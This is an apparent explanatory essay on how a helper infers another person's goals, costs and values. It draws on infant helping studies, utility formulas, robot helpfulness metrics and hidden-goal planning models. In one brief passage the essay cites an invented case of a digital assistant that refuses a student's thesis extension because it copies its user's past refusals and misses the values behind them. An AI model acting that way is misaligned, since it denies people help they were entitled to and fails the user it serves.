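# What a helper must know about another's values

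## Helping as a decision: the basic terms

Helping is action for another's benefit. One agent, the helper, spends time, effort or money so that another agent, the helpee, gets what it wants, or gets it more easily. Developmental psychologists study how children come to do this, economists and philosophers argue over whether one person can judge another's good, and computer scientists try to build machines that assist people. In all of these fields, the helper must choose among several actions, and the best choice depends on facts about the helpee that the helper usually cannot see: what the helpee wants, what it finds burdensome, and how much it cares.

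*Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) describes a much-discussed example from an experiment with 18-month-olds. In one staged scene, a man with his hands full of magazines walks up to a closed cabinet and bumps into its doors. The child goes over and opens them. The man is a near-stranger who has not asked for anything, and the child gets neither a reward nor praise.

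### What the child had to work out

In *Deciding how to help*, a 2021 blog post, the cognitive scientist Todd Gureckis tried to list the inferences behind this small act. The child had to notice that the man needed help, judge that a child could provide it and that nobody else was going to (there was another adult in the room), and guess what he was trying to do. Then the child had to choose an action. Gureckis thinks this step is particularly complicated because opening the doors was only one option. The child could also have taken some of the pile to free the man's hands, or gone to fetch another adult. A slightly older child could have advised him to put the pile down first. A toddler has little strength for holding books and few words for giving advice, so opening a door is probably the easiest way for it to help.

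Gureckis does not claim that the child went through all this. If the man grunts, the grunt may amount to a request. The child may have often seen adults open doors for people with full hands, and copied them. The child may also have taken the odd laboratory situation as a game.

The experiment rules out some of the simpler explanations. Warneken and Tomasello paired every task with a control version in which much the same thing happened, but the adult had no problem that the child's action would solve. In the control for the cabinet task, the man bumped into the doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. A child who just liked opening doors would have opened them about as often in both versions, but the infants opened them significantly more often when he seemed to want the magazines inside. A more specific habit, such as opening the door when someone carrying things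 faces it, could still produce that pattern.

### Where infants helped and where they did not

Each of the 24 infants did ten tasks, five in the version with a problem and five in the control version, so every comparison had twelve children on each side. After the mishap, the man looked only at the object for ten seconds, then looked back and forth between the object and the child for ten more, and then named his problem aloud ("My marker!"). Of the helping acts, 84% came in the first ten seconds, before he looked at the child or spoke, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once.

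The results by task were much less even.

| Kind of problem | More help than in the control | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Paper ball, marker, clothespin | Cap |
| Physical obstacle | Cabinet (closed doors) | Chair (a bottle on the seat) |
| Wrong result | Books (one slips off the stack) | Clips |
| Wrong means | Flap (a spoon in a box with an unnoticed opening) | Rake (blocks deep in a box) |

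Infants handed back the paper ball, the marker and the clothespin on more than 60% of occasions, but helped little or not at all with the rake and the chair. With only twelve children in each group, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, but the low rates for the rake and the chair still need explaining. A familiar caretaker tested three young chimpanzees on similar tasks, and they helped reliably only when she was reaching for something.

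Later work supports the broad finding. The 2024 review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* cites a replication of the out-of-reach task and observations that infants help in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though at somewhat different rates.

### Working out the goal and working out the means

Warneken and Tomasello suggested that some goals are easier to read than others. An outstretched arm, for example, makes the goal plain and suggests how to help. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, reexamined the ten tasks and argued that this explains only part of the pattern. They distinguish goal-inference, working out what the helpee is trying to achieve, from means-inference, working out what went wrong and which action would fix it. Means-inference also includes judging whether the helper is able and allowed to take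 that action, and whether it is worth the effort.

Unclear goals account for some of the results. A man who bangs into a cabinet might be trying to get around it or doing it for fun, which could explain why infants helped less often in that task than with dropped objects. In the task with the clips, the goal may have been too clear. Several clips already stood in a row on a board and three lay loose, so even in the control version a child could reasonably think the man wanted the loose ones added.

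The rake, the chair and the cap do not fit this account, because the man's goal was obvious in each case. He was reaching for blocks behind a transparent wall, trying to sit down, or reaching for his own cap. Bridgers and Gweon point instead to what the children had done beforehand. The experimenters had let them open the cupboard doors and lift the flap before the test, but the children had only watched someone else use the rake and had had no chance to clear anything off the chair. The cap belonged to the man, and the infants may have been unsure whether they could touch it. Bridgers and Gweon rightly call these comparisons speculative, since the experimenters did not deliberately vary practice or ownership. The comparisons also make the cupboard scene less impressive, because the child who opened the doors had already tried them.

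A better test keeps the goal fixed and varies only the cause of the trouble. Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017), in *How can I help?*, ran one with 52 two- and three-year-olds. The children explored three toys that looked alike, each with a yellow button on one side and a red button on the other. The yellow button played music on two of the toys and did nothing on the third. The red buttons never did anything. A woman who had seen none of this then came in, pressed the button on top of one of the toys, heard no music, and asked the child to help her play some. The button on top was yellow for half the children and red for the other half.

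If the yellow button makes no sound, the toy is the broken one. A silent red button gives no evidence about the toy, whose chance of being broken stays at one in three, because the woman has pressed the wrong side. The children helped accordingly. After the yellow button failed, 73% of them went to the other toys, compared with only 27% after the red button failed. The rest of the red-button group went to the toy she already had. She had said that she wanted music, so different guesses about her goal cannot explain the gap.

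It is unclear why the children chose her toy. After a failed red button, every toy had the same two-in-three chance of working once someone pressed its yellow side, so a child did not need to choose hers. The children may have been drawn to a toy that someone else was using, or they may have chosen the more informative test, since turning her toy over would show whether she or the toy was at fault. Bridgers and colleagues leave this open, and they grant that some children may have wanted the music for themselves. But even those children would have had to work out why the toy was silent, which is the ability in question.

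Gureckis raises a different worry, about the split between goal and means. He suggests that a helper may not make separate inferences about the two, but may just plan the best course of action given a picture of the world and of other people's minds, counting the other person's good among its own aims. He adds that the two views may be closer than they seem. The cupboard example supports him on one point, since the same bump is evidence about both what the man wants and what is stopping him. The two labels are still useful for saying where help went wrong, because a helper can misread the goal, or read it correctly and choose the wrong means.

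### Costs, rewards and values

A helper may know the goal and see several ways to serve it, but still not know which is best. Gureckis argues that if I put in effort to make things easier for you, I have to judge what you really value. The woman with the toy wanted music, but the helper can't tell from her request whether she also wanted that particular toy to work. If she did, a new one from the tray is second best.

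To state the problem exactly takes a few terms, and psychologists have borrowed them from economics. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people from early childhood understand one another by means of costs and rewards. A cost is what an action takes from the agent who does it, as that agent feels it. For the man at the cabinet the cost of opening the doors himself lies in setting the pile down, pulling the doors open and picking everything up again. A reward is what an outcome is worth to an agent before costs come off, here the worth to him of having the magazines put away. Utility is the reward minus the cost:

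utility = reward − cost

Suppose having the magazines in the cabinet is worth 12 to him, on some scale of his own, and doing the whole job alone costs him 8. His utility is 4. If the child opens the doors and his cost falls to 2, his utility rises to 10. The reward is still 12, so the whole gain of 6 comes from the lower cost. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues, 2025) bases its formal definition of helping on gains of this kind.

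A goal is the outcome an agent is pursuing now, such as getting the magazines into the cabinet. An agent's values are everything that determines its rewards and felt costs, including how much each one matters to it. The man's values include how much he likes a tidy room, how badly his back hurts when he bends, and whether he minds a small child handling his magazines. Two men with the same goal could differ on all of this, and the same help would then be worth different amounts to them.

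Jara-Ettinger and colleagues stress that costs and rewards are subjective in this way, though people also have much in common. A longer walk is usually harder than a short one, and two cookies are usually better than one, so a helper can begin with some idea of another person's costs and rewards. Sometimes, though, the action itself is the reward, as when someone out for a stroll gains nothing from a lift. The theory is about how people make sense of one another, and its proponents do not claim that anyone actually calculates utilities. They note that the original version from economics fails to predict what people do in many economic settings.

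Gureckis calls the problem of spending one's effort on what another person values "value alignment", a phrase he takes from computing, where it is popular but loosely defined. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, cite a review of 94 papers on the subject, 79% of which neither defined nor described values. They begin with an invented case in which a digital assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because its user has always refused such requests. The user would have granted this one, because the student has had a family emergency, but the assistant had only the user's past decisions, not the values behind them. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom, because developers, users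 and the people a system affects often want different things.

That objection matters a great deal for public policy but much less in the cupboard example, where there is one helper and one helpee. The part of value alignment relevant to helping is the match between the helper's action and the helpee's values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this mathematically as a robot that tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing at the start what that reward is.

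### Choosing under uncertainty

A helper who is unsure of the helpee's goal can still choose sensibly by comparing the expected values of actions. An action's expected value is the average of what it would be worth in each possible case, weighted by the probability of each case. Updating means using Bayes' rule to change those probabilities when new evidence comes in.

In this version of the earlier example, the man is equally likely to want the magazines inside the cabinet or on top of it. Opening the doors adds 6 to his utility if he wants the magazines inside, but subtracts 2 if he wants them on top, because the open doors get in his way. Taking half the pile adds 3 in either case. The expected value of opening the doors is half of 6 minus half of 2, which is 2, so taking half the pile is the better way to help, ignoring any loss of utility to the child.

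Now he bumps into the doors and stands there looking at them, with the pile still at waist height. Suppose 80% of men who wanted the magazines inside would do this, and 20% of men who wanted them on top. If 100 men were split evenly between the two goals, 40 who wanted the magazines inside and 10 who wanted them on top would do it. So the probability that he wants them inside rises from 50% to 40 out of 50, or 80%. Opening the doors is now worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 on average. Taking half the pile is still worth 3, so opening the doors is now the better choice.

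The child learned something about the man's goal from the bump, but much less about the 6, the 3 and the loss of 2, which depend on his back, his patience and his feelings about his magazines. If he hated standing and waiting with a full load, taking half the pile might add 5 to his utility instead of 3. The child would then do better to take it, even at 80%.

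## What counts as helping, and when it is worth the helper's cost

The calculation for the man at the cabinet included his gain but not the child's effort. A helper deciding whether to act has to weigh the two against each other. In *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023) propose that a helper acts to raise the utility the helpee gets from its own action, by lowering the action's cost or raising its reward. Opening the cabinet lowers the cost. Telling a man on his way to buy peaches which stall has the ripe ones raises the reward, since he gets better fruit for much the same walk. Onlookers usually find rewards harder to judge than costs because more of a thing is not always better. For example, someone who needs to make a call gains nothing from having two phones instead of one.

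On the same account the helper gets something too, because the helpee's gain is rewarding to the helper. As a formula:

helper's utility = w × (change in the helpee's utility) − helper's own cost

The weight w is how much the helper values a unit of the helpee's utility relative to a unit of its own. At w = 1 the helper cares about the helpee's gains as much as its own, at w = 0 it does not care about them, and below zero it wants the helpee to do worse. Helping is worth the cost when w is greater than the helper's cost divided by the helpee's gain.

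Suppose an adult bystander is near the cabinet. Opening the doors saves the man 6, as before, and costs the bystander 1. Taking the pile and putting everything away saves him 8 and costs the bystander 2. Opening the doors is worth 6w − 1 to the bystander, and doing the whole job is worth 8w − 2. A bystander whose w is below 1/6 will do nothing, one whose w is between 1/6 and 1/2 will open the doors, and one whose w is above 1/2 will do the whole job. Two people can agree about what the man wants and still choose different ways of helping, because they care about him to different degrees.

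The formula does not specify why w is above zero. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra mention that the helpee may be a relative or may return the favour, or that rescuing them may improve the helper's reputation. A negative w amounts to spite, but people also obstruct one another without spite. For example, two passengers who want the last seat get in each other's way even if neither cares what happens to the other.

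### Collaborating, giving and obeying

Osborn Popp and Gureckis, in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, distinguish helping, which is putting effort into someone else's goal, from collaborating, which is working towards a shared one. A couple carrying their sofa upstairs are collaborating, and a neighbour who takes one end is helping. Collaborators have reason to keep their total effort low, so one of them may sensibly make the other's part harder if that saves more effort overall. A neighbour who made the couple's part harder to make his own easier might also lower the total, but he would not be helping them by doing so.

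Unlike giving, in which an object passes from one person to another, helping has no recognisable outward form, because it can serve any goal by any means. A gift may also not help if the recipient has no use for it. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra therefore leave handed-over objects out of their analysis. An infant who watches one puppet pass a ball to another may see only a gift, whether or not the second puppet wanted the ball.

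Obeying someone means doing what they said. This usually helps them, because people tend to ask for what they want. But if a cook making custard asks for the salt when she means the sugar, an assistant who only obeys will pass the salt, while one who wants to help will pass the sugar or ask which she meant. A mother who puts a hat and scarf on a child struggling to get out into the snow is disobeying the child, but if she is right about the cold, she is also helping.

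Adults seem to look for an effect on the helpee when they decide whether something is help. The 2023 review describes an experiment by He and colleagues (2020) in which adults watched ambiguous scenes of moving figures. They were most likely to see help when a figure's action was a poor way to reach an object for itself and made another figure's task easier. The participants chose or rated answers the experimenters supplied, including "helping", so we can't tell from the experiment what they would have said unprompted.

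### Trying to help and succeeding

The definition so far concerns what the helper aims to do. A young child who joins in with the grocery shopping may be trying to help and still slow the parent down. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg use this example in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* to argue that actually helping is a matter of cause and effect. To tell whether the child helped, we have to compare the actual trip with the one the parent would have made alone. Some philosophers define harm by the same kind of comparison, as making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

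Wu and colleagues built this comparison into a computer model and tested it with a simple game. A red figure tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue figure can push or pull boxes, which red cannot do. Blue's reward is a fixed multiple of red's. This multiple corresponds to w, so blue tries to help if it is positive and to hinder if it is negative. The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning, which means finding the intention that would make sense of blue's moves. It also simulates red's journey many times without blue, with some randomness, and counts how often the outcome differs from what happened. A weighted sum of the two results predicts how much responsibility people will assign to blue for red's success or failure.

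In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 of these scenes. Fifty rated what blue intended, 50 how likely red was to have succeeded without blue, 50 how much effort blue had made, and 50 how responsible blue was. In two of the scenes, blue was plainly trying to help and red got to the star. Red could have got there alone in one but not the other, and people rated blue as more responsible for the success when red had needed the help.

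In the second experiment, with 150 people and 24 scenes, red could now guess at blue's intentions and wait for help, and blue could exploit this. In one scene, blue went to a box and picked it up as if to clear the way, then left it where it was, so red had to turn back and ran out of time.

The fits below are correlations between predicted and average responsibility ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match.

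| What the prediction used | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features (outcome, steps, box moves) | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Combining intention and difference gave the best fit each time, but in the first experiment intention alone did nearly as well. In the second, the combined version best described only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility, and the others relied mainly on one of the two factors. The predictions in the table are based on other participants' average ratings of intention and difference, not on the scenes alone, so they show that judgements of responsibility, intention and difference are related. But the model's simulations matched those average ratings well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97.

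The third experiment examined the helpee's part in a failure. A hundred people judged rounds in which red failed, and half of them had first seen an earlier round with the same pair. In some pairs, blue cleared a path in both rounds, but red used it in the first and went another way in the second. In others, blue blocked red the same way both times. People who had seen the earlier round held red more responsible for the failure (72.7 on a scale of 100, against 44.0) and blue less responsible (49.9 against 59.5). The fit to people's judgments was 0.98 for blue. For red, Wu and colleagues simulated what would have happened if red had drawn the right lesson from the first round, and the fit was 0.79. A helper can do its part and still achieve nothing if the helpee does not expect the help or does not use it.

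These experiments are weaker evidence about the word "help" than they may seem, because people rated responsibility, not whether blue had helped. The comparison also covered only whether red would have reached the star, not how easily. If blue saves red six steps on a journey that red would have finished anyway, blue makes no difference by this test, even though it has raised red's utility. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a figure can change how another succeeds without changing whether it does.

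They also leave open which alternative to compare with. If the other adult in the cabinet experiment had been about to open the doors, the man would have been hardly worse off without the child, and the child would get almost no credit. If we instead compare with a case where nobody opens the doors, the child gets full credit. The man might reasonably thank the child based on the second comparison. But a helper deciding where to spend effort should use the first, because opening doors that someone else is about to open adds nothing.

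### Help measured in steps

Roboticists have turned the comparison into a number. Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, define it like this:

helpfulness = cost of the task for the human alone − cost for human and robot together

In their example, a person wants to make a blueberry pie, and the cost is the number of steps until it is ready. The person needs 9 steps alone, but only 6 with a robot that can preheat the oven while the person fetches the butter. The robot's helpfulness is the 3 steps saved, or 33.3% of the original cost. A robot that boils water for spaghetti instead scores 0, and a clumsy one that drops the flour scores below 0. If the person could make the pie only with the robot's help, the score is infinite. If the robot makes the pie impossible by cutting the oven's power cord, the score is minus infinity.

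The score depends on the situation as well as on the robot. In a simplified simulation of making a pie, the same robot saved 4 steps when the kitchen was tidy (6 steps with it, 10 without) and 8 when ingredients were piled on top of one another (8 with it, 16 without).

Unlike the star game, this measure counts help that only makes a task easier. But someone has to decide whose costs to include. Freedman and colleagues point out that if only the human's effort counts, the robot scores highest by doing all the work, which makes it a "lackey" and rewards the human's laziness. They suggest treating idleness as a cost too, since waiting takes time. That makes sense for a person in a hurry, but not for one who enjoys sitting down while someone else cooks.

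Counting steps also goes wrong when the helpee likes the steps. Suppose a driver offers a lift to a hiker who is on the road to a mountain hut mainly for the walk. The walk is worth 10 to her, being at the hut is worth 2, and the effort lowers her utility by 3. Her utility is 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 on foot and only 2 by car. The lift would save her steps and time but lower her utility by 7, so it is no help. Freedman and colleagues allow for such cases with the example of a delivery driver who likes freeways and dislikes residential streets. For him, the robot should set the cost of freeway driving below the cost of doing nothing. If the robot took over the freeway driving, he would lose the part of the route he enjoys.

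A helper can also make it easier to do something the helpee does not want to do. If a ranger clears a fallen tree from a short path to a lake, a hiker going to the hut gains nothing. She is worse off if she takes the path by mistake because it now looks like the main route. A ranger who cleared it for her sake was still trying to help, because he was acting to raise what he thought was her utility. He was wrong about her goal, whereas the driver was right about her goal but misjudged her costs and rewards.

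### What young children take helping to be

Children might help without having this idea of helping. In 2025, Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues tested whether they have it, beginning with 12-month-old infants. The infants watched cartoons in which a yellow circle had to go a long way round a wall to reach a strawberry, unless a green square moved an obstacle to open a shorter way. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so if they thought the square was trying to save the circle effort, they should look longer when it did this badly or not at all.

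Each of three experiments had 24 infants. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the results are if infants tell two scenes apart than if they do not, so a value below 1 is evidence that they do not.

| What varied in the final scenes | Expected scene | Unexpected scene | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square opens the shorter or the longer of two routes | 17.8 seconds | 20.8 seconds | 0.54 |
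| Square moves an obstacle that is in the way or one that is not | 16.4 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 0.11 |
| Circle goes straight to its goal or makes a needless detour | 10.0 seconds | 17.3 seconds | 323.59 |

The 0.54 is too close to 1 to be conclusive. The 0.11 favors no difference by about nine to one, even though one of the two actions was of no use to the circle. The last experiment shows that the infants could follow the cartoon, because they clearly expected the circle not to waste its own effort, but they gave no sign of expecting the square to save the circle effort.

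The team then tested 64 three-year-olds over video calls, using an animated character called a kobo that likes apples. In one part, the children helped the kobo themselves by choosing which of two rocks to move. Each rock blocked a gap in a wall, and one gap was nearer to the kobo. When there was a single apple behind the nearer gap, 58.7% of the children chose the rock that gave the kobo the shorter trip, compared with 45.3% when there was an apple behind each gap. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected from guessing.

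In the other part, the children watched two more kobos each move a rock, and said which had helped. When one opened a shorter route and the other moved a rock that made no difference, 61.4% picked the one that had helped, which is just above guessing. When the other kobo blocked the short route, 64.1% did. Many children were reluctant to choose when neither kobo had blocked the route, and 33 of the 64 first answered "both", compared with 4 when one had.

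The children had some success in recognising who had saved the kobo effort, but when they helped it themselves, they did not save it as much effort as they could. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues had predicted that they would choose the more helpful rock, since moving either one took the same effort. They offer several explanations. Three-year-olds may find it hard to compare two possible futures, whereas in the watching task both actions had already happened. The children may have pictured themselves somewhere on the screen and chosen the rock nearest to them. Or they may have thought that either rock would do, because the kobo could not get an apple while both gaps were blocked, and moving either rock made it better off. On that view, the children understood helping but were content with any amount of it. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues loosely compare this to adults who give to charity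 without paying much attention to how much good each charity does.

The results also bear on two simpler ideas of helping that children might have. One is that helping means making success possible. The children's answers in the watching task count against this, because they credited a kobo with helping even when the green one could have walked round the wall by itself. The other is that helping is a kind of teamwork. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues reject this because teammates would have chosen the shorter trip when moving the rocks themselves. That argument is weaker, because if three-year-olds cannot compare two possible trips, they would have failed the rock-moving task whichever idea they had. The watching task also always came second, so practice may have improved the answers.

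### What helping costs the helper

The children lost nothing by moving the rocks. Osborn Popp and Gureckis studied helping that leaves the helper worse off, using an online game they call the Farm Task. Two strangers each control a farmer, one red and one purple, and take turns collecting vegetables and carrying them to a barn. Each player's final score is the number of vegetables of their own colour in the barn multiplied by their remaining energy. Walking uses energy, so a red farmer who fetches a purple vegetable loses energy and gets no points for the vegetable. The instructions did not mention helping, and players earned a bonus of up to $5 based only on their own scores.

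The final data came from 314 pairs of players, and each pair played twelve games with different layouts. Osborn Popp and Gureckis varied the cost of walking, whether players could see their partner's score, and whether the two backpacks were the same size. They registered their predictions in advance, and the registered tests supported only the prediction that players would help more when their backpack was bigger than their partner's. Even this test was not conclusive, because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution that the amounts of help did not follow. However, a later regression, which estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others in the model fixed, gave the same result.

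Doubling the energy used by walking made no detectable difference in helping between pairs. Within a game, though, energy mattered a good deal. Players helped less often the farther they were from their partner's nearest vegetable, and more often when they had plenty of energy left. They also helped more when vegetables of the two colours grew mixed together, which often put a partner's vegetable close by.

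The regression also gives a rough price for helping. In games where a player helped, that player's score was lower by 5.91 points (95% interval 2.47 to 9.33). In games where a player's partner helped, the player's score was higher by 30.48 points (27.06 to 33.94). If these figures stand for the helper's cost and the helpee's gain, the formula gives the weight at which helping breaks even:

w = 5.91 / 30.48 ≈ 0.19

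A player who cared about the partner's points a fifth as much as about their own would have had reason to help. This is only an illustration, because the two numbers are averages over many games with different amounts of help, and nobody assigned players at random to help or not. Helping may also have saved some helpers energy. A game ended only when every vegetable was in the barn, and passing a turn used 5 units of energy, so a player with no vegetables of their own left to collect could sometimes save energy by fetching a partner's vegetable from close by.

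Helping doesn't prove that w was above zero either, because the player may have expected help in return. Players were more likely to help when their partner had helped on the turn before, and when the partner had helped more over the whole session. Simulated players who always went to the nearest vegetable did not show this pattern. If helping once makes the partner help in one extra game with probability p, a player who cares nothing for the partner expects to gain 30.48p points in return for the 5.91 given up. That breaks even at p = 0.19, the same figure as before, because the calculation is the same. From the moves alone, it is hard to distinguish such a player from one who cares a little about the partner.

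Outside a game, the costs and benefits come without numbers. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, wrote 100 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as a shopper who cannot reach a can of tomato paste on a high shelf. A group of 215 people each said how likely they were to help in 50 of these situations, and 140 of them later rated possible motives in 20. Statistical analysis reduced twelve of the ratings to two factors, a cost to the helper and a benefit. The model that best predicted people's choices was a simple one:

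utility of helping = −k × cost + (1 − k) × benefit + b

Here k is the weight a person gives to cost relative to benefit, and b is the person's readiness to help whatever the situation. The share of people willing to help ranged from 22% to 99% across the situations, and the model's predictions correlated with the actual shares at 0.82. The model did better than six alternative models, one of which added a bonus for emergencies.

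This is good evidence that people weigh costs against benefits when they think about helping, but (1 − k) is not the weight w. The benefit factor combines eleven ratings, including relief from guilt, reputation and self-image as well as the good done to the other person. Someone with a low k might care a lot about others or about feeling generous. The choices were also imaginary, so participants could say they would stop and reach for the can without having to do it. Wu, Song and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, so the model needs a fresh test.

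### Comparing one person's gain with another's cost

The sum in the Farm Task was easy because both players earned points by the same rule and for the same kind of bonus. As long as a point mattered about equally to both, 30 points to one could be set against 6 to the other. The man at the cabinet and the bystander have no common unit, and his gain of 6 was on his own scale. If we multiplied all his numbers by ten, he would get 120 from the reward, lose 80 by working alone and gain 60 from open doors. He would still make the same choices, so nothing he does can show which set of numbers is right. But the bystander, who still loses 1, would now break even at a w of 1/60 instead of 1/6, so a weight on someone else's utility has no definite meaning until the two scales are matched.

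The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could scientifically compare one person's gain with another's loss. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he argued that observation can show which of two things a person prefers, but not that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. People make such comparisons every day, but he thought the comparisons rest on convention. In a 1938 article, he retold a story about a Brahmin who, on hearing the utilitarian view that everyone's happiness counts equally, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he did not see how anyone could prove who was right.

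John Harsanyi, also an economist, thought this too sceptical. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he wrote that people make the comparison by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing rather than their own. He argued that if two people are alike in everything anyone can observe, there is no reason to suppose that one feels everything ten times as strongly. That answers the Brahmin, who had no evidence of a difference. The argument helps less when two people visibly differ, because someone then has to judge how much a given difference in temperament or history changes the strength of a feeling.

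The philosopher Daniel Hausman drew a different lesson in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). He argued that if utility means only how well a person's preferences are satisfied, the one defensible way to compare people is to put everyone's worst possible outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 1. But then a person with modest wishes gets close to 1 with very little, while a person with grand ambitions can live comfortably and still be far below 1. That doesn't mean the modest person has the better life. Hausman concluded that well-being must be something other than having one's preferences satisfied. He did not deny that one person can be better off than another.

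How much of this a helper has to settle depends on the choice it faces. A bystander who has already decided to spend a minute helping the man, and only has to choose how, does not need to make comparisons between people. Opening the doors and taking half the pile require about the same effort, and the man's own scale is enough to determine which is better for him. To decide whether to give up the minute, the bystander has to weigh the man's gain against the bystander's own trouble. But this can be a decision about how much to do for a stranger, and Robbins objected only to presenting such decisions as scientific findings. The dispute matters most when two people need help and there is time to help only one. Then the helper has to judge whose gain is larger, or decide on some other ground, such as which of them is in greater need.

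## When the right help depends on the other's values

Someone who has decided to help a particular person still has to choose how, and the choice often depends on only a small part of what that person wants. Suppose a woman is carrying a box to either the attic or the kitchen, and her neighbour wants to help but does not know which room she is going to. Both routes go through the same closed door, so opening it saves her two minutes either way. Carrying the box to the right room for her saves six minutes, but carrying it to the wrong room delays her by six, because she has to go and get it back.

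| What the neighbour does | Minutes saved if the box is for the attic | Minutes saved if it is for the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 2 | 2 |
| Carries the box to the attic | 6 | −6 |
| Carries the box to the kitchen | −6 | 6 |

If p is the probability that the box is for the attic, carrying it there saves her 6p − 6(1 − p) = 12p − 6 minutes on average. When p is above 2/3, this is more than the 2 minutes that opening the door saves her. Likewise, carrying the box to the kitchen is best when p is below 1/3. Between 1/3 and 2/3, he should open the door.

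The same rule works for any number of actions and things the helpee might want. The helper chooses the action with the greatest expected saving over all the sets of values the helpee might have. The table includes only the woman's minutes. If the neighbour's effort matters too, he has to weigh it against her saving, as the bystander at the cabinet did.

### Knowledge that would change the choice

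A helper does not need to distinguish between two sets of values that call for the same help. The neighbour opens the door whenever p is between 1/3 and 2/3, so learning that p is 0.6 rather than 0.5 would not help him. He also does not need to know why the box is being moved. Whether she wants the attic for storing winter clothes or for a spare bedroom, he would carry the box to the same place.

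Decision theorists call the worth of knowing something its value of information. *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (2023) describes this as the expected gain in value, or fall in cost, from having the information. If the neighbour knew the destination, he would always save the woman 6 minutes, so the value of knowing it is 6 minutes minus the time he could save her without knowing.

| Probability of the attic | Best action without knowing | Average saving | Value of knowing for certain |
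|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Open the door | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | Open the door | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | Carry to the attic | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | Carry to the attic | 4.8 | 1.2 |

These figures are the maximum value of finding out, before subtracting the time or trouble of asking. A less reliable clue is worth less, and may be worth nothing. If p is 0.5 and the neighbour overhears a remark that points to the right room 60% of the time, p moves to 0.6 or 0.4. He would open the door in either case, so the remark is worth nothing. A remark that was right 80% of the time would lead him to carry the box, for an average saving of 3.6 minutes, so it would be worth 1.6 minutes.

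The value of knowing the destination also depends on what help he can give. If a bad back keeps him from carrying anything, knowing it is worth nothing to him. If someone else has already opened the door, the helper has no safe way to help, and at p = 0.5 knowing the destination is worth the full 6 minutes.

Designers of household robots use versions of the same calculation. *NOPA* (2023) describes an assistant that works out how much time each piece of help would save and how likely the person is to need it. It also considers its own effort and how much the help would change the house, so that it can put back objects that turn out to be unnecessary. In the box example, the loss of 6 minutes accounts for undoing help in this way. If the neighbour dropped the box on the attic stairs, perhaps no amount of saved time would make up for it.

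### The hidden-goal model

In the example so far, the neighbour makes a single choice. But once he has opened the door, he can see which way the woman turns and offer to take the box the rest of the way. Opening the door may be worth more than two minutes, because it leaves him free to help again when he knows more. To calculate how much more it is worth, he needs a model of the whole sequence.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, built one, which they call a hidden-goal Markov decision process. It has these parts:

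- the possible states of the world, such as where the woman is and which doors are open;
- a finite list of goals she might have, with a starting probability for each;
- the actions available to her and those available to the helper, who can usually also do nothing;
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each of the others;
- the reward or cost of each action, given her goal;
- her policy, meaning how likely she is to take each action in each state, given her goal.

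At the start, a state and a goal for the helpee are chosen at random. The helpee and the helper then take turns. The helper sees the state of the world and everything the helpee does, but not her goal. After each of her actions, it updates the probability of each goal, using her policy to judge how well the action fits that goal. The only rewards are the helpee's. They add up until she reaches her goal or time runs out, and the helper tries to maximize their expected total.

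Only the goal is hidden, but a "goal" can stand for a whole set of values because the rewards can depend on it in any way. The list of possible goals could include both "attic, and glad to hand over the box" and "attic, but wants to carry it herself." Such a list grows quickly, though. If people differ in ten independent yes-or-no ways, it needs 1,024 entries.

If the helper knew the goal, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Because it doesn't, it must plan for every sequence of events it might see, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems, and most computer scientists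 doubt that one exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle known to be this hard into a problem about helping. In the puzzle, two players take turns setting the variables of a formula to true or false, and the question is whether one of them can always make every clause true. In the helping version, the helper is that player and the helpee sets her own variables at random. Her hidden goal is one of the clauses. A method that always determined whether perfect help was possible would also solve the puzzle.

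Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological because the helpee's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. By contrast, a woman going to the attic reveals her goal as soon as she starts up the stairs. The result rules out a fast method that works on every problem, but good methods may still exist for the problems people usually have.

### When a wrong offer costs nothing

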